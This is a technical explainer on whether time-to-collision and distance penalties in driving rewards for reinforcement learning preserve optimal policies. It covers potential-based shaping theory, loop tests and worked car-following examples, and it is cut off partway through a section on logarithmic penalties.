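# Whether time-to-collision and distance shaping terms preserve optimal driving policies

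## What are surrogate safety terms, and how do they enter a driving reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. Researchers use it to train driving agents, mostly in simulators, for tasks such as following another car or crossing a busy intersection. A typical driving reward combines a large penalty for a crash with a positive reward for progress along the route. Some designers add a term based on how close the car comes to other vehicles, measured in metres or in seconds until a collision.

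Surrogate safety terms are reward terms based on surrogate safety measures, which come from traffic engineering. These measures are numbers computed from vehicle motion that stand in for crash risk. Engineers wanted them because crash records accumulate slowly. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a crash has to happen, be reported and be mapped before it can inform any remedy. At an intersection, a measure only describes the traffic, but adding it to a reward also affects the driving, since the agent adjusts its behavior to increase its reward. The added term may therefore change which policies are best. If the set of best policies is the same with and without the term, this property is called policy invariance.

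### Car following as a decision problem

Car following is about the simplest case in which the issue comes up. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) define the state at each moment as the follower's speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds, the spacing between them, the distance to the next traffic light and the light's colour. The action is the follower's acceleration, between −4 and +2 m/s². The simulator then advances by 0.04 seconds. The follower's speed changes by the acceleration times 0.04, the spacing changes by the speed difference times 0.04, and the leader's new speed comes from a recorded or simulated trajectory. The agent receives its reward, sees the new state and acts again.

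This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. This is an idealization in traffic, because the state cannot include the leader's intentions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for agents that observe only part of the true state.

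A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards over a drive:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy has the highest available expected return. Several policies can be optimal, so policy invariance concerns a set of policies. The discount factor γ sets how many steps ahead the agent effectively looks, so its horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so a reward 6.9 seconds away counts half as much as one now. With the same γ and steps of 0.04 seconds, a reward only 2.8 seconds away would count half as much.

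The true reward represents what the designer wants from the drive. A shaping term is something the designer adds to that reward to make learning easier.

### Time to collision, gap and headway

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s, so they will collide in 4 seconds unless a driver changes speed or direction.

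If the leader speeds up to 15 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the leader goes faster still, the formula gives a negative number, which is meaningless as a time until impact. TTC is therefore defined only while the gap is closing, which excludes much of ordinary driving. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, examined 745,540 frames of car following on an expressway in Nanjing and found that the follower was no faster than the leader in 51.2% of them. This is a single site, but one would expect a figure near half anywhere, because a driver who keeps a roughly steady gap spends about as much time falling back as catching up.

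A reward function still has to return a number in those frames, and designers supply one in several ways. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) sets TTC to infinity when the predicted paths do not meet. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) keeps the closing speed in the denominator at or above a tiny positive constant, so TTC is finite but can be very large. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) uses the inverse, closing speed divided by gap, and sets it to 0 when there is no collision course. If a penalty applies only below a threshold of a few seconds, all three methods produce no penalty. The choice matters if a designer feeds raw TTC into the reward, where an enormous value could outweigh every other term.

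The distance gap is simply the 20 metres between the two cars. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, here 20/15 or about 1.3 seconds. This is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Neither measure depends on whether the gap is closing. However, headway grows without limit as the follower slows to a stop. Kumar and colleagues chose a distance-based term for this reason, because cars often stop at traffic lights.

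Traffic engineers have many other measures, including the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (the steady braking that would just prevent contact) and post-encroachment time (the interval between one road user leaving a conflict area and another entering it). Post-encroachment time is awkward to use in a reward because it is known only after the encounter ends. Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict; the TTC defined above suits cars in the same lane but can be misleading where paths cross.

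| Situation | Gap | TTC | Time headway | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s | 20 m | 4 s | 1.3 s | 0.63 m/s² |
| 15 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s | 20 m | undefined | 1.3 s | none |
| 1 m/s behind a stopped car | 2 m | 2 s | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² |
| Stopped behind a stopped car | 2 m | undefined | undefined | none |

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer TTC to gap and headway. They argue that a small TTC is specific to situations that need an immediate response, whereas a small gap may be harmless. That seems right at road speed, but the third row of the table is a counterexample at low speed. A car creeping forward in a queue has half the TTC of the car closing at 5 m/s, though it needs less than half the braking.

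### Three forms of the term

Here, r is the reward without the safety term, R is the reward with it, s is the current state and s′ is the next state.

By far the most familiar form is a penalty at each step:

R = r − w·c(s), with c(s) = 1 − (TTC/τ)² if TTC is below the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise.

Kumar and colleagues use this c, with τ = 4 seconds and a weight w of 1.5. The value of c rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at contact. Other designers use cruder terms. For example, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) subtracts a flat 0.1 from the reward on every step with TTC under the threshold. The threshold is also a matter of judgement. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 2 seconds and gives 1.5 to 5 seconds as the usual range.

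Because the penalty recurs at every step, how long TTC stays below the threshold matters as much as how far below it falls. Suppose a follower brakes so gently that TTC stays at 2 seconds for one second. With Kumar and colleagues' numbers, the penalty is 1.125 per step over 25 steps, or about 28 before discounting, and twice that if TTC stays there for two seconds. The total penalty that a policy collects over a drive, before weighting, is its exposure. For a flat penalty without discounting, exposure is proportional to an existing traffic-engineering statistic, time-exposed TTC, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* defines as the time spent at or below a chosen TTC. A penalty that grows in proportion to the shortfall below the threshold adds up to a related statistic, time-integrated TTC.

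A designer can instead multiply. If p is the reward for progress in the current step, then

R = p·m(s), with m(s) between a small positive floor and 1.

*Beyond Policy Support* multiplies route progress by six such factors, including one for TTC with a floor of 0.1, and then subtracts a separate penalty for near-critical TTC. Because of the floor, the TTC factor alone can't make the reward for progress negative. Multiplying progress p by a factor m gives p − (1 − m)·p, which is the same as subtracting a penalty proportional to progress. At the same TTC, a fast car therefore loses more reward from this factor than a slow one, and a car that makes no progress loses none.

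The remaining form is a difference of potentials. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds the discounted change in it:

R = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For instance, let Φ be TTC divided by 4 seconds, capped at 1, and equal to 1 whenever the gap is not closing. Let γ = 1 for simplicity. When TTC drops from 4 to 2 seconds, the agent loses 0.5. It loses nothing more while TTC stays at 2 seconds, and it regains the 0.5 when TTC returns to 4. The total is zero however long TTC stayed low, whereas the per-step penalty would have kept accumulating. Under certain conditions, a 1999 theorem guarantees that adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The same TTC reading can go into any of the three formulas, so knowing that a reward uses TTC is not enough to determine whether it preserves the optimal policies.

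How common such terms are depends on the task. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source simulator best known for urban driving. They list a collision penalty for 72 papers, a term for distance to an obstacle or the car ahead for six, TTC for two, and time headway for one of those two. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) likewise suggests that safety is usually a one-off penalty at the moment of collision and that only a few studies go beyond it. In car following, by contrast, rewards are usually built around desired speed and distance and also include TTC and headway, according to Li and colleagues. The same survey finds that driving rewards in general are typically weighted sums, which is the additive form.

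### Three jobs a designer may have in mind

Sometimes a designer is satisfied with the true reward and adds a safety term only to help the agent learn faster. The agent receives a crash penalty at the moment of the crash, after the mistake that caused it. At 0.04 seconds per step, the agent takes a hundred actions between a TTC of 4 seconds and the impact, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of them were at fault. *LA-RL* (2025) gives a similar reason for adding a TTC term. It says that when a collision penalty is the only safety signal, the agent may explore poorly until it crashes, or may become far too cautious. A term added for this purpose should help the agent find the best policy without changing which policy is best, so invariance is the right property to require.

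In other cases the designer suspects that the reward, as the agent experiences it, penalizes danger too little. The crash penalty may be too small. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent that receives a small penalty for every moment it waits behind an obstacle blocking the road. If the wait is long enough, the total exceeds the penalty for crashing. The simulator may also contain too few dangerous situations. Kumar and colleagues note that recorded traffic rarely calls for maximum braking, and an agent that never meets a hard-braking leader can follow very closely without being penalized. Laughter's calculations give an idea of how much risk may be missing. Among frames that a 1.5-second TTC threshold classifies as safe, 14.3% would have ended in a collision if the leader had braked at 6 m/s² and the follower had responded equally hard one second later. Those braking rates are assumptions,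 and the figure doesn't measure how often leaders brake that hard. It also means that a TTC penalty would itself miss much of this risk. If the optimal policy follows too closely, a term that is certain to preserve that policy cannot correct it. The term has to move the policy in the right direction and by about the right amount.

Other designers simply want larger gaps. Kumar and colleagues reward a desired gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel (24.5 metres at 15 m/s) because passengers dislike sitting close behind another car, even when the computer could manage it safely. *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) likewise penalizes gaps larger or smaller than a target that grows with speed. In these cases the distance term is part of the true reward, so there is no earlier optimum for it to preserve, and the question of invariance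 arises only for any further terms the designer adds.

A term's formula alone does not show whether the term measures an outcome the designer cares about or is there for shaping. Li and colleagues list TTC and relative distance among the safety outcomes that a reward should measure, but later list "increasing the separation distance" to surrounding vehicles among common shaping terms. Kumar and colleagues introduce their TTC penalty to prevent collisions, observe that it can make the car stay too far back, and add the desired-gap reward partly to counter that. Whether staying too far back is a fault of the penalty depends on what the designer wanted the penalty to do.

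## What does potential-based shaping guarantee?

In an early case of an added reward going wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

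Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through a small version in which the bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step between positions costs 1 and the step into the goal earns 100, so a straight ride from the far end earns 97. If the designer adds 3 for every step between positions in the right direction, the straight ride earns 106. But a step back followed by a step forward now earns −1 + 2 = 1, so without discounting, the agent can always earn more by turning back once more before it finishes, and its total reward has no limit.

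Klassen fixes this by taking the 3 away whenever the bicycle moves back. He assigns the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, assigns the goal 9 as well, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. A step back and a step forward together now reduce the total reward by 2, as they did originally. Every ride from the far end to the goal earns 9 more than it originally did, however much the bicycle wanders, so the straight ride is best again.

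### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this repair works in general and that, in a certain sense, it is the only one that does. Suppose a designer adds a term F(s, a, s′) to the reward when action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The term is potential-based if there is a potential Φ such that F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition.

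The first half of the theorem is that a potential-based F is sufficient to preserve the optimal policies. A policy is optimal with F exactly when it is optimal without it, for any true reward and any dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another).

The second half is necessity. If F is not potential-based, then for some dynamics and some true reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automatic feature selection, restates it this way in its appendix.

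If γ is 1, sums of rewards can grow forever, so the theorem then assumes that every policy eventually ends the task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus published a result like the theorem's first half in 1975, and the 1999 paper added the partial converse.

### Why the added terms cancel

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of one drive. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted once by γ, and the third is discounted twice. Together they come to

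[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on along the drive. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the drive goes on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these shrinks to zero. (A drive that ends needs a potential of zero in its terminal state.) The return G′ with the term is therefore

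G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs*, the initial state does not depend on the policy, so the agent cannot influence the difference between the shaped and original returns. The potential Φ must be bounded, so a designer who uses time-to-collision as the potential must cap it.

A small example shows the cancellation. It uses the potential from the previous section, TTC divided by 4 seconds and capped at 1, with γ set to 0.9 to keep the numbers short. A steady driver keeps TTC above 4 seconds throughout, while a close driver lets it fall to 2 seconds for one step and then recovers.

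| Step | Discount | Φ, steady driver | Added reward | Φ, close driver | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 | −0.10 | 1 → 0.5 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 → 1 | −0.10 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 → 1 | −0.10 | 0.5 → 1 | +0.40 |
| All later steps | 7.29 in total | 1 → 1 | −0.10 each | 1 → 1 | −0.10 each |
| Discounted total | | | −1.00 | | −1.00 |

Over the whole drive, both drivers lose exactly 1, the potential of the state they started in. Only this total has a sensible interpretation. The individual rewards look odd, because the steady driver loses 0.1 at every step for doing nothing wrong, and the close driver loses less than that in the second step.

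The same cancellation applies to averages over many possible drives. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Other traffic is unpredictable, so the same action can lead to many different drives, but they all begin in s and all lose Φ(s):

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the action with the highest Q-value before shaping still has the highest one afterwards.

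The 1999 proof, which Klassen reproduces, derives this equation differently. The Q-values of an optimal policy satisfy the Bellman equation, so each one equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q.

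### The ranking of all policies

The cancellation holds for any policy, optimal or not. Suppose three driving policies have expected returns of 80, 74 and −20 from a starting state with potential 1. Adding the shaping term lowers each return by 1, to 79, 73 and −21. The term therefore preserves the full ranking of policies and the differences between their returns. This is a stronger guarantee than policy invariance, which concerns only the optimal policies.

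Potential-based shaping also preserves how far each policy falls short of the best possible return, which is useful because a trained agent rarely reaches the exact optimum. If a policy falls 2 points short with the shaping term, it also falls 2 points short without it. The term also doesn't change how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state. *Reward Shaping* includes both results. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which Ng and colleagues mention as the other familiar harmless change, keeps the order of the policies but scales the gaps between them.

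The shift in return depends on the state in which a drive starts. With the capped TTC potential, shaping lowers the return by 0.25 for a drive that begins at a TTC of 1 second and by 1 for a drive that begins on an open road. Two policies can be compared on average shaped return if both face the same mix of starting states, because the average shift is equal. The shaped return of one policy in dense traffic is not comparable with that of another on an empty motorway, even if the task is otherwise the same.

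### The converse, and why it does not settle a particular case

To prove necessity, one has to show that every term that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some case. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives a three-state construction modelled on the 1999 one. From state s₁ the agent can go directly to s₃, where the task ends, or go there through s₂. A potential-based term adds the same total on both routes. For any other term, the totals differ for some choice of states. Let Δ be the total on the detour minus the total on the direct route. To construct the case, let the true reward be Δ/2 on the direct route and zero on the detour.

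Suppose that s₂ is a moment of low TTC, and that the term subtracts 4 for entering it and nothing anywhere else. Then Δ is −4, and the direct route's true reward is set to half of that, −2, perhaps because the route is slower. Without the term, the detour is better, at 0 against −2. With the term, the direct route is better, at −2 against −4. Setting the direct route's true reward to half of Δ reverses the ranking for any nonzero Δ, positive or negative.

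In the proof, the shaping term is fixed first, and the dynamics and true reward are then chosen so that the term changes the best policy. A driving designer already has a particular road, particular vehicles and a particular true reward. If the direct route in the example had a return of −5 instead of −2, the detour would stay best with the same term, at −4 against −5. A penalty also leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy never incurs it, since the penalty can then only make the alternatives worse. A designer whose TTC term is not potential-based has therefore lost a guarantee, but whether the best policy changes depends on the size of the term and the other rewards in the task. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes a similar reservation, that other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

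One such assumption is that a car's position cannot jump between steps. The 1999 proof allows any state to follow any other, so a car could be 50 metres behind its leader at one step and 2 metres behind at the next. Ruling this out mostly does not make more terms safe. Jenner and colleagues take a list of possible transitions and ask which terms preserve the optimal policies for every true reward and for all dynamics that stay within the list. With discounting and bounded rewards, only potential-based terms do, provided that whenever two different states can follow a given state, there are two different actions that can lead to them.

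Kumar and colleagues' version of car following doesn't quite meet this condition. The follower's acceleration fixes its own next speed, so two next states that differ only in the leader's speed require the same action. This leaves room for some harmless terms of another kind. For example, on drives of fixed length behind a recorded leader, a bonus for the leader's speed adds the same amount for every policy, because the follower cannot influence it. The same argument doesn't apply to TTC or distance terms, because the follower's driving affects both.

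Jenner and colleagues also show how to check a term without guessing a potential. They compare potential-based shaping to gravity, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the difference in height and not on the path. With discounting, the number of steps matters too, so a potential-based term must give the same discounted total on any two routes with the same start, end and length. One pair of such routes with unequal totals proves that the term is not potential-based. To prove that it is, comparing two-step routes is often enough. If any two moves out of a state can always lead to a common state one step later, equal totals on all such pairs of routes prove that the term is potential-based.

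### Changing potentials, histories and several agents

The 1999 theorem concerns a fixed potential that depends only on the current state. Designers have often wanted something more flexible, such as a potential that a program keeps improving while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allow for this by adding the time to the formula:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

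where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is then exactly the one it loses on leaving, and the sum cancels as before. If the program instead recalculated the potential of s between arrival and departure, the two numbers would no longer match. An earlier view was that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko's proof needs no such condition, and they illustrated it with agents whose potentials were random numbers that never settled.

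A potential can also depend on everything that has happened so far. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to name intermediate goals in navigation tasks and used a potential that rises with each one the agent reaches. This potential depends on which goals the agent has already passed, so it is a function of the history of states. The shaping terms still cancel, with the history in place of the state. In driving, the lowest TTC so far would be a potential of this kind. However, an agent that observes only the current state would receive rewards it cannot fully predict.

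*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) goes further and allows potentials to depend on arbitrary variables in tasks that end, provided that what remains of the sum after terms cancel does not depend on the action the agent has just taken. Other researchers have extended the method to potentials that depend on actions.

When several agents learn at once, such as two cars approaching the same junction, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual aim is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) applies the cancellation to one agent at a time, holding the others' policies constant, and concludes that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Lu and colleagues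 also proved this result and its converse.

However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which of them the agents find. In their 2011 paper, Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on a game in which coordinating earns 10, failing to coordinate costs 10 and a safe alternative earns 9. They repeated each experiment 100 times:

- Without shaping, the pairs ended up coordinating 72% of the time.
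- With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so 100% of the time.
- With a potential that favoured failure to coordinate, the figure fell to about 0%, and the pairs took the safe alternative instead.

Even the last potential did not teach the agents to keep failing, because repeated failure is not an equilibrium. The agents did learn to keep failing from bonuses that were not potential-based, including a bonus of 30 for entering the failure state. At a junction, "the first car yields" and "the second car yields" may both be equilibria. A potential based on time-to-collision could then determine which one two learning cars settle on, and the theorem would still hold.

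### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a more exact account of what the term does during training, for a single agent with a fixed potential. It compares two learners that use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The first learner receives a potential-based term, while the second never does but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s.

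Suppose the first learner's estimates all start at zero, γ is 0.9, and a step with no true reward takes the car from potential 1 to potential 0.5. The first learner receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55 from the shaping term, so its estimate of zero is 0.55 too high. The second learner's estimate starts at 1, and it discounts the next state's value to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate is also 0.55 too high and both learners make the same correction. Wiewiora shows by induction that their corrections stay equal as long as they have the same experiences.

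The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values within a state will behave identically with either table. Almost all selection rules in use work this way, including the common rule of usually taking the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally taking a random one.

So a fixed potential amounts to an initial guess about how good each state is, and the effect of that guess fades as the agent learns. Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table, provided mainly that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate gradually decreases. A TTC penalty at each step has a lasting effect because it changes the values that the estimates converge to.

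The starting values can still greatly affect how long training takes. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which the agent has to find a goal. If the starting values are too low, search time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and no randomness in the environment, it grows only polynomially. A poorly chosen potential can therefore slow training badly without changing which policy is best.

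The ideal potential is the optimal expected return from each state. Lu and colleagues show that with this potential, an agent can find the best action by comparing expected shaped rewards one step ahead. These values are unknown before training, so designers approximate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the return when each step gives a reward of -1. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this sort substantially reduced learning time. Judged as an estimate of return, a TTC potential between 0 and 1 would give very little guidance in a task where the penalty for a crash is 100.

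Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that Wiewiora's equivalence fails for potentials that change over time, because no starting table can account for the later changes. A single agent still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, but it may explore differently on the way. Wiewiora's proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Speeds and gaps vary continuously, and driving agents usually store their estimates in a neural network, where a designer can't simply write in the starting values. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be worthwhile in such cases, since the designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one that the agent's representation could not express.

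## Is a time-to-collision penalty potential-based?

The usual TTC penalty, which the agent receives at every step where TTC is below a threshold, is not potential-based. This is easier to prove by adding up the penalty over a drive that returns to its starting state than by using the definition to rule out every possible potential.

### The loop test

Without discounting, a potential-based term adds up over any drive to the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The total is therefore zero if the drive ends in the state where it began. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), states this as a condition on every cycle of states. One example in the slides is a soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball. Each touch adds reward, so the robot vibrates next to the ball and never tries to score.

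Suppose a car follows a leader that drives at a constant speed. The car starts with a TTC of 6 seconds and closes in until TTC is 2 seconds. It then brakes, falls back and speeds up until its speed and gap return to their starting values. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each of the ten steps with TTC below 4 seconds, and no penalty while the gap is opening. The penalties over the loop total −10, whereas a potential-based term would total 0, so no potential can produce this penalty. With the flat penalty of 0.1 in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the total would be −1, equal in size to that paper's reward for reaching the goal.

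A negative total around a loop fails the test just as a positive one does. In both cases the added term gives the agent an incentive, either to avoid the loop or to seek it out.

The car must return to the same state, not just the same TTC. A car 30 metres behind its leader and closing at 5 m/s has a TTC of 6 seconds, and so does a car 60 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s, but their potentials may differ. Some states can never recur. For example, Kumar and colleagues include the distance to the next traffic light, which keeps shrinking as the car drives. Jenner and colleagues' comparison still works in that case. It uses two drives with the same start, end and number of steps, which would receive the same total from a potential-based term. If one car holds a steady gap while the other closes in and falls back, the totals are 0 and −10, so the penalty is again not potential-based.

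Applying the penalty less often does not fix the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus avoids the build-up of a repeated one but can still change which trajectories are preferable. The same is true of penalties. If the agent received a penalty of 1 only when TTC dropped below 4 seconds, the term would still sum to −1 over the loop. The sum is zero only if the agent also receives +1 when TTC rises above 4 seconds or the gap stops closing. The term is then the change in a potential that equals 0 when TTC is below 4 seconds and 1 otherwise.

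### Staying in one state, with discounting

When γ is below 1, a potential-based term no longer has to sum to zero around a loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that it does. A loop of n steps from state s adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), and staying in s for a single step adds

(γ − 1)Φ(s).

With γ = 0.99 and a constant potential of 10, the shaping term is −0.1 at every step, which looks like a small safety penalty. If the potential is −10 instead, the term is +0.1 at every step. The agent still gains nothing by staying there, because over an endless drive the term adds −Φ(s₀) to the discounted return whatever the agent does.

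So with discounting, a penalty that keeps accumulating could still be potential-based. Jenner and colleagues' proofs contain the extra step needed to decide whether it is. If the agent can stay in a state, that state's potential must equal the reward for staying there divided by (γ − 1). The rewards for all other transitions must then be consistent with that potential.

An inverse-distance penalty shows how this goes wrong. Let the agent pay 1 divided by the gap in metres at each step, with γ = 0.99. A car that holds a steady gap of 20 metres pays 0.05 per step, so the potential of that state must be −0.05/−0.01 = 5. At a steady 10 metres it pays 0.1 per step, and the potential must be 10. The closer position needs the higher potential. If the car takes 50 steps to move from one to the other, a potential-based term would have to add

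0.99⁵⁰ × 10 − 5 ≈ +1.05.

The actual penalty over those 50 steps totals between −2 and −4, so it is not potential-based. A potential-based term can penalize the car for staying close behind its leader only if it also rewards the car for getting that close.

The argument for TTC is slightly different because a car can't stay in a state with low TTC, since the gap is closing and the state changes at every step. But a car can hold a steady gap of any size without incurring a TTC penalty, so if the penalty were potential-based, all these steady states would have a potential of zero. The penalties over any drive from one steady gap to another would then have to add up to zero. They don't when a car closes quickly from 30 metres to 10, because it incurs penalties while its TTC is below the threshold and receives no positive reward to offset them. The TTC penalty is therefore not potential-based,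 whatever its threshold or weight, and the same argument applies to Kumar and colleagues' graded penalty.

### Why only a constant penalty passes

A more general argument covers penalties on any measure. Let c(s′) be the reward that the designer adds when the agent arrives in state s′, with the weight and the minus sign included. This term is potential-based if some potential satisfies

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = c(s′)

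on every possible transition. Rearranging gives

Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) − c(s′).

The right-hand side does not depend on s, so all states that can lead to s′ in one step must have the same potential.

Imagine a simulator that rounds gaps to whole metres. A car at 20 metres and a car at 19 metres can both be at 19 metres one step later, so their states have the same potential. So do the states at 19 and 18 metres, and so on along the road. If chains like this connect all the states, the potential is a single number k, and

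c(s′) = (γ − 1)k,

which is the same in every state. Without discounting it is zero. A safety penalty is supposed to be larger in dangerous states than in safe ones, so it cannot pass. (A constant penalty can still cause trouble in tasks that end.)

If the penalty instead depends on the state s that the agent is leaving, all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves this version. It studies how to infer a reward from observed behaviour, where shaping terms are a nuisance because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. It defines two states as linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, a shaping term that depends only on the state must be constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement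 learning* (2021) shows that this condition is also necessary for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant.

The links do not always connect every state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a grid coloured like a checkerboard, where every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so cells are linked only to cells of their own colour. With discounting, a penalty for every black cell is potential-based on this grid, because all routes from the same start reach black cells at the same steps. If the agent can also stay where it is, the two colours become linked and the penalty is no longer potential-based.

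Car following without rounding is another exception, though a narrow one. In each step the gap shrinks by the closing speed times the length of the step, so two states can lead to the same next state only if the difference between their gaps exactly equals the difference in how much those gaps shrink. Chains of such states do not connect all states, and at least one penalty that varies between states is potential-based. This penalty subtracts the distance by which the gap shrinks in each step and adds it back when the gap grows. If the simulator keeps speeds constant within a step, this amount depends only on the speeds in one state. Without discounting, its total over a drive is the final gap minus the initial gap, so it is potential-based, with the gap as its potential. The TTC penalty does not have this property, because the agent gets nothing back when the gap grows.

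Randomness can also loosen the result, because the equation above has to hold on every transition, while the best policy depends only on the average added reward for each action. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases in which all states are linked and the potential still varies from state to state, and proposes a stricter condition on the transition probabilities. I don't expect randomness to make a TTC penalty preserve the best policy, since a car behind a steady leader can control its own gap quite precisely.

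### Logarithms, headway bonuses and factors

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a crash penalty with a continuous term based on TTC or headway. The crash penalty belongs to the true reward, so only the continuous term has to be potential-based.

Many car-following rewards use a logarithm of TTC. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds log(TTC/7) whenever TTC is below 7 seconds. In its recorded traffic, 10% of TTC values were below that threshold. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) uses log(TTC/4) below 4 seconds. Suppose TTC in the ten low steps of the loop is 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 seconds. With natural logarithms, these steps add −4.6 under the 4-second version and −10.2 under the 7-second version, which also penalizes the steps between 4 and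 7 seconds. The logarithm changes the size of each step's penalty, but every penalty is still negative, so the sum over the loop can't be zero.

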